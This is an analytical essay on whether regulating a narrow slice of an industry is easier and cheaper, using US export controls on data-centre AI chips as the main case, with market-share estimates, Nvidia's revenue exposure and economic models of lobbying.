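# The political economy of regulating a small part of a large industry

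## The claim that narrow rules are easier to pass and cheaper to keep

A narrow rule is a regulation that covers one product and leaves the rest of its industry alone. Governments usually adopt one when a product has both ordinary and dangerous uses. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, and the fast computers that forecast the weather can also simulate nuclear explosions. A government that wants to stop the dangerous use must decide how much of the ordinary trade to restrict along with it, and officials and researchers have often said it should restrict as little as possible.

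The political argument for regulating only a small part of an industry is that such a rule is easier to pass and cheaper to keep. This claim consists of three predictions. The lobbying prediction is that the industry will spend less on fighting the rule, because most firms have little to lose from it. The compliance prediction is that firms will spend less on obeying the rule or showing that it does not apply to them. The damage prediction is that the rule will have little effect on the products, companies and countries it does not cover. One prediction can fail while the others hold. For example, an industry might lobby hard against a rule that costs almost nothing to obey.

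The best-known recent case is data-centre AI chips, the processors used to train or run AI models. They make up only a few of every 100,000 chips sold but bring in a third to a half of the chip industry's revenue. The United States has restricted their export since 2022, and most recent versions of the claim come from the debate over those restrictions.

### How an export control on chips works

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get government permission, called a licence, before sending a product to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. A seller works out which entry on the control list covers the product, checks the destination, buyer and intended use, and applies for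 a licence if the rules require one. BIS judges the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. Under case-by-case review, it starts without that presumption. A change in review policy can therefore open a market without any change to the list of covered products.

US controls also cover many goods made in foreign factories, if US technology or equipment went into making them. Without that coverage, the chip controls would not apply to most of the chips they target, since factories in Taiwan make the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design.

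AI chips developed from civilian products. Nvidia was founded in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games. It invented the graphics processing unit (GPU) in 1999 and turned towards AI after University of Toronto researchers used its chips in 2012 to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, according to ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Data-centre AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 do enormous numbers of calculations at once and depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and scarce. Gaming GPUs are closely related to them. BIS separates the two mainly with thresholds above which a chip comes under the rule. The most important threshold is for total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power.

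The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is the trade association that US chipmakers pay to speak for them jointly. Its members include Nvidia and companies that sell no data-centre AI chips.

### Who makes the claim, and which part of it

Much of the AI version of this claim goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere. It argues that governments can govern AI more easily through computing power, or "compute", than through data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them. The paper also warns that badly scoped controls could harm privacy and the economy and could concentrate power. The first safeguard it lists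 is therefore to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. It uses "AI chips" to mean only high-end, data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI.

Sastry and colleagues make the damage prediction in a conditional form. They argue that policymakers have to build narrowness into a rule and then maintain it by periodically revisiting the list of controlled technologies. They also warn that a narrow rule on large-scale computing will not cover specialised models that need little computing power but can still be dangerous.

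*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the clearest case that narrow rules are cheap to comply with. It applies the prediction to training runs, the computations that produce a new AI model. Several governments already give extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and 10^26 arithmetic operations has become a common threshold. Belfield reasoned that only a few companies can afford a run of that size, and only once or twice a year. He expected such runs to cost billions of dollars soon, so notifying a regulator and documenting the risks would add only a small fraction to a company's spending. Developers below the threshold would be spared the burden, which he called "targeted and low".

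The arithmetic is hard to fault as long as the most capable models continue to need the most computation. Belfield calls this his key assumption and grants that his proposals lose much of their appeal without it. But a company may still pay lobbyists to avoid a cost that is small relative to its budget, particularly if the rule might one day let a regulator refuse permission for a run. Belfield also observes that regulating these runs means regulating the largest technology companies in the world. He says this to show that small developers need not worry, but it also means that the rule applies to the firms best able to fight it.

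*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a far more ambitious proposal. It drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The paper argues that this is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any household or ordinary office would come near the limit, and the effect on everyday computing would be small.

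Scher and colleagues also concede that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A treaty could leave every phone and laptop alone and still prevent much of the growth that investors in chip companies have already paid for. The damage prediction would then be true for some bystanders and false for others.

Supporters of narrow rules in Congress have used the claim to answer critics. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would make exporters fit covered chips with a mechanism that can verify their location, to keep smugglers from quietly moving them to China. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supporters responded to growing industry worries by stressing that the bill had always covered only data-centre-grade GPUs and not gaming ones. The sponsors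 were using the lobbying prediction to tell the rest of the industry that it had no reason to object.

The Chip Security Act's progress is ambiguous evidence that narrow rules are easier to pass. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The vote shows that a narrow bill can win over both parties, but it is poor evidence that the industry had no objections. The committee's text was also less strict than the 2025 draft, giving the Commerce Department a year rather than 180 days to impose the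 tracking mechanisms, a change that Rehman (2026) criticised in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. By November 2026 negotiators were considering including the bill in the annual defence act.

Most of these advocates treat concentration as a strength, and it does make enforcement easier. Belfield points out that each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Three companies are easy for a regulator to watch, but they can also easily agree on a common position, and each has a great deal to lose. Being easy to administer therefore does not necessarily make a rule easy to pass.

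### "Small yard, high fence"

Washington's slogan for this approach is "small yard, high fence", which means protecting few technologies but protecting them strictly. The idea predates the slogan. In 2010 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, argued for a shorter and better-guarded export control list and quoted Frederick the Great's maxim that he who defends everything defends nothing. Obama administration officials who were rewriting the lists spoke of higher fences around fewer items. In a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks added "small yard" to the phrase and warned that broad restrictions on technology ties with China would hurt American innovation.

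Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made "small yard, high fence" official policy. He used the image in a speech in October 2022, days after the first AI chip controls, and again at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, where he described the controls as "focused on a narrow slice of technology". He was responding to Beijing's charge that the United States had begun a technology blockade. The slogan has since spread beyond government, and Belfield has used the image of a high fence and a very small yard to argue for controls on AI chips.

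A "small yard, high fence" policy pairs a narrow scope with severe restrictions, though a regulator can set the two separately. Industry and allies tolerate the severity because the rule covers so little. This political bargain holds only if the government keeps the scope narrow after the rule takes effect.

### US rules on AI chips since 2022

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
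- October 2023: BIS tightens those controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on equipment.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for AI chips; in May BIS announces that it will not enforce it.
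- January 2025: A second rule makes chip factories check more carefully whom they are making advanced chips for.
- April to July 2025: The Trump administration halts sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the limits, then reverses itself three months later.
- December 2025: President Trump says that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.
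- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: BIS guidance confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered firms still need licences.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms, adds licence requirements for five more countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

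The severity of the controls has gone up and down over these four years. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the reversal of the H20 ban, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further that January. Even so, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

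The scope of the controls has mostly grown. The October 2023 package extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a client alert from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The AI Diffusion Rule went beyond hardware to cover the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed AI systems, according to the firm's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The newest rule covers services, and applies when a data centre gives Chinese-headquartered firms access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100s. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the threshold as a key issue on which companies should consider sending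 BIS comments. It describes a steady expansion since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule narrowed the scope on paper, although BIS had never enforced that rule.

### What the claim takes for granted

A product can be rare and still be hard to regulate. The predictions hold only under further conditions, which their advocates seldom state.

Whether a rule on data-centre AI chips covers a small part of the industry depends on the measure. These chips are a tiny share of units sold, which suggests that the rule will never affect most chip buyers and supports the prediction about damage. Compliance cost depends more on the price of the chip. A $100 security check would add about a third of one percent to the cost of an H100, which sells for about $31,000, but the same check would cost 20 times as much as a $5 washing-machine chip. Lobbying depends on how much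 money is at stake, and by revenue data-centre AI chips are not a small part of the industry.

The lobbying prediction also assumes that profits from the targeted product are spread across many firms. If a hundred firms each earn a little from it, each can hope that the others will pay for the campaign against the rule, and perhaps none will. If one firm earns nearly all of the profit, a rule that is narrow for the industry can cover nearly all of that firm's business. The relevant measure is a firm's exposure, the share of its profit that comes from the targeted product.

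Firms outside a rule save money only if they can tell cheaply that they are outside it. Under the second rule of January 2025, for example, factories must presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre AI chips unless they can establish otherwise, so the designer of an advanced chip with a different purpose may have to prove that it is not a data-centre AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers in certain countries with fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

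Finally, a narrow rule still restricts harmless buyers unless they can use an uncovered product or qualify for an exemption. Online shops and social media companies use large amounts of computing power for recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show each customer. BIS judged that these do not pose the same security threat and exempted them in its November 2026 rule. Substitutes can also undo a control. If a Chinese company finds a good enough Chinese chip, it avoids the American licence requirement and the American seller loses the customer.

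## How small the regulated product is: units, revenue and manufacturing capacity

Advocates of controls on AI chips usually measure the size of the targeted product by counting chips. It can also be measured by revenue, manufacturing capacity or destination, and the result differs for each.

### Counting chips

Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 factories made one high-end data-centre AI chip for roughly every 400,000 chips of all kinds. They also estimated that AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips, meaning those made with processes of 7 nanometres or below. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means newer.) The second comparison is more demanding because the processors in phones and laptops are made on similar production lines, so they are the products most likely to be affected unintentionally by rules on AI chips.

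Production has grown enormously since then. According to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, manufacturers will make just under 20 million AI chips in 2026, while the industry sold about 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds in 2025. Deloitte based its AI chip estimate on one leading company, which had secured about 800,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, for its main product in 2026. At about 20 chips per wafer, that makes 16 million chips, which Deloitte scaled up to the whole market using the company's share of roughly 80%.

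The division is then simple:

20 million ÷ 1.05 trillion ≈ 0.000019, or about 0.002%

AI chips make up about 2 in every 100,000 chips. Deloitte gives their share as "roughly 0.2%", which is a hundred times too high, perhaps because someone converted the fraction to a percentage twice. If AI chips were 0.2% of units, there would be 2.1 billion of them, and Deloitte's revenue figure of about $500 billion would put the average price at around $240. Dividing the same revenue by 20 million chips gives $25,000, which is close to what Nvidia has charged. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million H100s and H200s sold outside China, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips.

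The estimate of 20 million is uncertain because it depends on Nvidia's share of shipments and on what counts as one chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at about half of the units shipped by late 2025, with Google in second place, while Deloitte used 80%. If Deloitte's 16 million chips are only half of the total, the total is 32 million, or 3 in every 100,000. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100, contains two separate pieces of silicon, and Huang has counted 6 million chips where Epoch AI counts 3 million.

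Either correction still leaves the product at a few chips per 100,000. The share has nonetheless grown perhaps sevenfold since 2022, although the two estimates define an AI chip slightly differently. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped a total of about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. If Deloitte is right, the industry now makes about that many in a single year.

### Counting money

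Deloitte expected AI chips to bring in about $500 billion in 2026, or 51% of an industry total of $975 billion. In August 2026 the market-research firm Gartner (2026) put the share of the "AI data center ecosystem" at 36.5% of a total of $1,555 billion.

The two forecasts differ much less in dollars than in percentages. Gartner's 36.5% is $568 billion, somewhat more than Deloitte's figure. The industry totals differ far more, entirely because of memory chips. Deloitte expected memory revenue of about $200 billion in 2026. Gartner, using data eight months newer, expected $837 billion, up from $220 billion in 2025. Without memory, Deloitte's industry total is about $775 billion and Gartner's is $718 billion.

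Memory prices had soared in the meantime. Gartner forecast that revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, would more than triple in 2026, and that revenue from NAND flash, which stores files, would nearly quintuple. So AI chips' estimated share of industry revenue fell from a half to about a third, even though their sales kept growing. AI contributed to this fall, since Gartner attributes the memory boom partly to AI infrastructure. A regulator who had defined "small" by revenue share would have concluded that the product was shrinking.

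Definitions differ as well. Deloitte counts generative-AI chips. Gartner's ecosystem is broader and presumably includes the central processors, networking chips, power-management chips and optical parts that, its analysts say, growing AI clusters need. The SIA's definition is wider still. Its 2026 report covered all the semiconductors used in AI data centres and projected that their annual revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by 2028, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. Many of those parts do no AI calculations, and a rule written around TPP would not cover them. Deloitte's definition therefore comes closest to the targeted product.

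Deloitte's $500 billion figure is partly an inference. Its analysts first estimated about $300 billion. Then World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, raised its forecast for the whole chip market by $175 billion, and Deloitte attributed the entire increase to AI.

Nvidia's accounts offer a check on that number. Its data-centre business took in $272 billion in the nine months to late October 2026, according to its *Revenue by Market Platform* and the third-quarter results it published in November. The company expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its regulatory filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If the mix of products stays the same, data centres will bring in about $390 billion over the full year. Dividing that by the 80% market share that Deloitte gives Nvidia yields about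 $490 billion for all sellers, almost exactly Deloitte's figure.

But that sum includes Nvidia's networking equipment, which was 16% of its data-centre revenue the previous year. Without it, the estimate drops to about $410 billion, or a little over a quarter of Gartner's industry total. For the chips alone, "a third to a half" is somewhat high in 2026.

### Why a rare product can earn so much

One equation connects the unit share and the revenue share:

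revenue share = unit share × (average price of the product ÷ average price of all chips)

This is true by definition, because revenue is units multiplied by price, for the product and for the industry alike. In Deloitte's numbers, an AI chip sells for $25,000 on average. The average chip of any kind sells for about 93 cents, which is $975 billion divided by 1.05 trillion. An AI chip thus costs about 27,000 times as much as the average chip, and 27,000 times 0.0019% is 51%. (The 1.05 trillion is the count for 2025, but it appears in both factors and cancels out, so using it for 2026 does no harm.)

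The equation also suggests that AI chips are not an exception. Regulators often use a performance threshold to single out the dangerous versions of a dual-use product. Buyers pay more for performance, so the items above the threshold tend to be expensive, and the rule will usually cover a larger share of the industry's revenue than of its unit output. Raising the threshold reduces the number of units covered but raises their typical price. The pattern need not hold where the danger has nothing to do with performance, as with a cheap industrial chemical.

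### Counting factory capacity

Different kinds of chips compete for the same factories, so the size of the targeted product can also be measured by how much manufacturing capacity it uses. An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it in stacks and feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins the two, usually by a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

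Epoch AI estimated that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

Nobody publishes these shares, so Epoch AI had to build them up from other numbers, dividing an estimate of what the four designers used by an estimate of what the world produced. Epoch AI describes the supply side as follows:

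- **Logic dies:** it took TSMC's published revenue from its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes and divided it by the likely price of a wafer, $17,500 to $20,000 in the central case. It then scaled the result up to allow for the tenth or so of world capacity that other manufacturers own.
- **Packaging:** TSMC does not disclose its capacity, so Epoch AI drew a line between analysts' year-end figures. These were 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later.
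- **Memory:** it relied on a statement by the memory maker Micron that the HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI multiplied its estimates of chip sales by the amount of silicon, memory and packaging in each chip model. It shifted the results some weeks earlier, because factories make the parts well before the finished chip ships, and added the stock that Nvidia and AMD were holding. It then ran the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges, and reported the median.

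The number of chips is the least certain input. Epoch AI infers it largely from revenue and estimated prices, and most of the uncertainty ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* database, the source of these figures, span a factor of about two. An error in this number would move all three shares in the same direction, so it could not explain why one share is 12% and the others are over 90%. The contrast is therefore much more reliable than the exact figures.

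Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a later version of the work, estimates that the four designers' share of packaging fell to between 80% and 85% as TSMC expanded. It puts their share of advanced logic at about 11% and estimates that they used nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025. The HBM figure is partly an effect of export controls. China had been a major buyer, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024. The United States then restricted those sales, which contributed to a jump in the four designers' share in the next quarter.

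The logic figure is far above the "less than 1%" that Sastry and colleagues gave for advanced chips in 2022. Growth and Epoch AI's narrower definition of advanced explain some of the difference, but much of it comes from measuring the amount of silicon instead of the number of chips, because an AI chip's die is many times larger than a phone chip's. Epoch AI expects AI's share of advanced logic to rise as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process.

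HBM and CoWoS lines serve AI almost exclusively, while the lines that make advanced logic also supply phones, PCs and networking equipment. Deloitte concluded that a slump in demand for AI chips would probably not idle chip factories, because AI chips take up so little of their capacity, but could hurt some companies making packaging, memory, power and communications chips. A rule that sharply reduced AI chip production would presumably have similar effects.

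### One company's dependence on the product

Industry averages don't show how unevenly revenue is distributed. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned 93% of its revenue from data centres, or $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion. The full-year figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, in its annual report for the year to January 2026.

| Year ending | Total revenue | Data-centre share of revenue | Compute and networking share of segment profit | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | China's share of revenue |
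|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $60.9 billion | 78% | 85% | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $130.5 billion | 88% | 94% | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $215.9 billion | 90% | 93% | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Exposure is a share of profit, so the profit column is the closest measure of it. In the latest full year, operating income was 67% of revenue in Nvidia's compute and networking segment and 41% in graphics, its only other segment. The data-centre business therefore makes up an even larger share of Nvidia's profits than of its sales.

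The compute and networking segment covers more than AI chips. It also includes networking equipment and a small automotive business. Compute products for data centres, which are mostly AI chips and the servers built around them, brought in 75% of Nvidia's revenue that year. Even this lower figure is very large for a product that makes up 0.002% of the industry's output.

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market also depends on the measure. It has about half of the units and over 66% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts its share of AI accelerators at about 86%, based on analysts' estimates. The gap between half and 86% may again be due to price, if the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres cost much less each.

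Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard tool of competition authorities. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A firm with 86% of a market contributes about 7,400 points by itself. Akimitsu calculates a score of 4,174 for HBM, which three firms make, and 8,100 for advanced packaging.

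Some suppliers that don't design AI chips also depend heavily on them. HBM made up 40% of DRAM revenue at SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, in the last quarter of 2024, up from about 30% in the previous quarter.

### The sales that an export control restricts

The figures so far cover AI chips worldwide. A control on China restricts only sales to China, so the relevant figure is how much Nvidia earned from AI chips there.

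China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 20% to 9% in two years, as the table shows. In dollars, revenue from China doubled and then fell by a fifth. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, including gaming chips. They classify customers by the location of their headquarters, so the chips may have gone elsewhere. Nvidia adopted this method in late 2025 and applied it to the earlier years too. It estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end users in the United States and Europe. That leaves up to about $10 billion from end users elsewhere, possibly including China.

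Epoch AI estimates that the H20 and Nvidia's other chips for the Chinese market brought in around 15% of the company's AI chip revenue while it could legally export them.

Nvidia's forecasts in August and November 2026 both assumed no revenue from data-centre compute products in China. The company still beat the August forecast of $108 billion by almost $8 billion.

Measured this way, the chip controls look much narrower than the revenue share suggests. Even if all of Nvidia's revenue from Chinese-headquartered customers in its last full year had come from restricted chips, it would equal only about 2.4% of the industry's 2025 revenue, which Gartner puts at $809 billion. That figure understates what the controls cost Nvidia, because Chinese companies would have bought far more without them.

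Governments can also widen the restricted part without changing the product definition. The AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed worldwide licensing, making China a small part of a much larger restricted market. A tracking requirement like the one in the Chip Security Act would apply to exports in general, and customers headquartered outside the United States supplied 31% of Nvidia's revenue in its last full year. The same chip can account for a few per cent of the industry's revenue or a third of it, depending on which destinations a rule covers.

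### Which measure fits which prediction

Unit counts matter most for monitoring. An official registering every data-centre AI chip would have to track perhaps 20 or 30 million new ones a year, and could ignore a trillion others. There are few first buyers, and two direct customers accounted for 36% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. But direct customers are often distributors or server builders, so identifying the first buyer does not always identify the final one.

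The small number of regulated chips has not made them easy to monitor. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the AI computing power in the country. Regulated chips also remain a small share of units only while officials can tell AI chips from consumer ones, which Sastry and colleagues warn may become harder.

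Each firm's exposure is a better measure for studying lobbying than the industry-wide revenue share. Nvidia earns about nine-tenths of its profit from the segment that sells AI chips, while some other SIA members sell no AI chips. China's share of Nvidia's profit also matters, but a company that expects further restrictions will consider everything a rule might one day cover.

Predicting collateral damage requires the capacity figures. Most of the world's trillion chips are connected to AI chips mainly through the general state of the industry. The companies outside the AI chip business with the most at stake are those that share its production lines or suppliers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make memory for phones, cars and game consoles as well as for AI chips, and AI demand raised memory prices for all of those products in 2025. A rule that cut AI chip production could therefore lower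 a phone maker's costs while taking orders away from a packaging plant. A rule that only keeps chips out of one country may do neither if other buyers take the chips instead.

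## When a narrow rule meets little lobbying and when it meets a lot

How hard an industry fights a rule depends largely on how the cost is spread among firms. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s that a few firms facing large losses fight much harder than many firms facing small losses, even when the total loss is the same.

### Why many small losers do little

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why firms free ride, letting others pay for a campaign that would benefit them too. In a large group, no single contribution decides the outcome, so even firms that badly want the rule to fail may contribute nothing.

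Olson argued that small groups often escape this problem, particularly if one member is much larger than the rest. That member may gain so much from winning that it would pay for the whole campaign alone. The smaller members then benefit for free, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A large firm whose political interest nobody else shares does not face the problem at all, because it keeps whatever its lobbyists win.

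Olson used the difficulty of organising large groups to explain why individual American industries were good at winning tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation and social welfare laws. Most industries contained few firms and could organise, but the business community as a whole was a large group and struggled to do so. If Olson was right, a government that spreads a cost over all of business will meet less effective resistance than one that puts the same cost on a single industry.

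The more narrowly a rule defines the product it targets, the fewer firms make that product, and the less any of them can gain by waiting for the others to pay for lobbying. Data-centre AI chips come close to the extreme case of a single firm, because Nvidia takes most of the revenue.

### How much the most affected firm would spend

A small model gives an idea of how large the difference can be. Suppose that a rule would cost a firm V million dollars if it passed, and that the firm can spend X million dollars on lobbying to make this less likely. The first lobbyist probably achieves more than the fiftieth, so let the spending lower the chance of passing by k√X, where k measures how effective lobbying is. On average the firm gains

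V × k√X − X

The first term is the expected loss that it avoids, and the second is the bill for lobbying. One more dollar of lobbying brings in kV/(2√X) dollars, an amount that shrinks as X grows. The firm does best to keep spending until that return falls to one dollar, which happens at

X = (kV/2)²

If k = 0.002, $1 million of lobbying lowers the chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points. This value is illustrative, but the ratios below do not depend on it.

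Two hypothetical rules would each cost an industry $10 billion. The first takes the whole amount from one firm. Its V is 10,000, so it spends (0.002 × 10,000 ÷ 2)², or $100 million, and lowers the rule's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. The second takes $1 billion from each of ten firms. One of these firms alone would spend (0.002 × 1,000 ÷ 2)², or $1 million. Once that million has been spent, another dollar would bring each firm less than a dollar, so no firm spends more. Together, the ten firms spend $1 million and lower the chance by 0.2 points.

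An industry with one large firm and many small ones falls in between:

| Who bears the $10 billion | Total lobbying | Fall in the chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten firms losing $1 billion each | $1 million | 0.2 points |
| One firm losing $5 billion, fifty losing $100 million each | $25 million | 1 point |
| One firm losing $10 billion | $100 million | 2 points |

In the middle row, the large firm pays for all the lobbying because, by the time it stops spending, another dollar of lobbying is worth only two cents to each small firm.

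The ten equal firms would do better to cooperate. Together they would spend $100 million and each make a net gain of $10 million, compared with $1.9 million when each acts alone. A trade association can arrange this only if its members pay their share. Many associations keep their members partly by selling them things that outsiders cannot get, such as trade statistics and credit references. Olson thought that large groups could lobby only as a by-product of such services or of compulsory membership.

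In the model, total lobbying spending depends on the largest loss the rule imposes on any one firm, not on how many firms it covers, so narrowing a rule does not reduce lobbying if the firm with the most to lose is still covered. Suppose a regulator drafts a rule that would cost one chipmaker $10 billion and fifty other firms $100 million each, and then exempts the fifty. Lobbying spending stays at $100 million, because the fifty would not have spent anything on lobbying. Halving the largest loss, however, cuts lobbying spending to a quarter of its previous level. A regulator could soften the rule for the most affected firm by phasing it in, restricting sales to fewer destinations, or letting the firm sell a weaker version of the product.

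The hundredfold gap depends on the assumption that the chance falls with the square root of lobbying spending. If it fell with the fourth root, so that returns diminished faster, the single firm would spend about 22 times as much as the ten. Some gap remains for any such curve, because spending rises more than in proportion to the loss. A more serious weakness is that the model includes only money. The fifty exempted chipmakers also had employees, customers and factories in fifty places, and members of Congress may care about those even if the firms never hire a lobbyist. Exempting the firms removes that source of opposition, so the lobbying prediction is more plausible for congressional votes than for lobbying spending.

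V is also an amount of money, not a share of the firm's business, so a big enough firm can have a large V even if its exposure is low. Exposure probably matters in other ways. A company that depends on one product may be fighting for its survival, and would then spend more than the average loss alone would justify. A diversified company has reason to avoid antagonizing the regulators and customers of its other products.

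### What politicians want besides money

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, treats regulation as something that industries seek out, because the state can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler argues that an industry offers votes as well as resources in return for political favours. He holds that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry", and that burdensome regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, is the exception.

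Stigler's argument is the best theoretical case for the lobbying prediction. Winning legislation costs money, and much of that cost does not shrink in proportion to the industry. He therefore expected the smallest industries to have practically no access to the political process unless they had some special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly populated district where they matter a great deal to the local representative. A rule aimed at a small, poor and scattered industry should meet little resistance. But small here means having little money and few votes, so an industry that sells few items at $25,000 each is not small in Stigler's sense.

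A rule's opponents also compete with its supporters. Stigler illustrated this with the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. States set looser limits where more farmers owned trucks, where the average rail journey was long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Sam Peltzman extended the theory in 1976, reasoning that a politician who wants support will not give an industry everything it asks for, because at some point each further favour loses more support among consumers than it gains from producers.

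Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, turned the competition into an auction. Interest groups offer political contributions in return for trade policies that they like, and each makes the best offer it can, given what the others are offering. Politicians weigh the money against the welfare of voters. In symbols, they try to maximise

G = C + aW

where C is the total of contributions, W is the economic welfare of the whole population, and a is the number of dollars in contributions that would make up for a one-dollar loss of welfare. If a is large, lobbying money buys little.

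Goldberg and Maggi (1997) tested the theory on American trade protection in 1983 and estimated that a lay between 50 and 88, which they called surprisingly high. At the lower figure, lobbyists would have to offer $50 million to make politicians accept a policy that costs the public $1 million. If the estimate holds for other policies, a firm with a great deal to lose may still fail to stop a rule that politicians believe is good for the country. But the result concerns tariffs and similar barriers, whose harm to the public economists can at least measure in dollars. There is no agreed dollar value for keeping a chip out of a foreign weapons programme. When the effect on public welfare is that uncertain, a company can get further by disputing it than by contributing more, and much of Nvidia's case against the chip controls has been that they hurt American interests.

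The benefits of a rule can be as concentrated or as scattered as its costs. The political scientist James Q. Wilson built his account of regulation on this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), a reminiscence by a former colleague, credits the basic idea to Theodore Lowi, who had argued in 1964 that "policies determine politics". Wilson's four cases are:

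| | Benefits spread widely | Benefits go to a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread widely** | Majoritarian politics, such as a national pension scheme | Client politics, such as import quotas that raise the price of oil |
| **Costs fall on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as clean air laws | Interest-group politics, such as railways against truckers |

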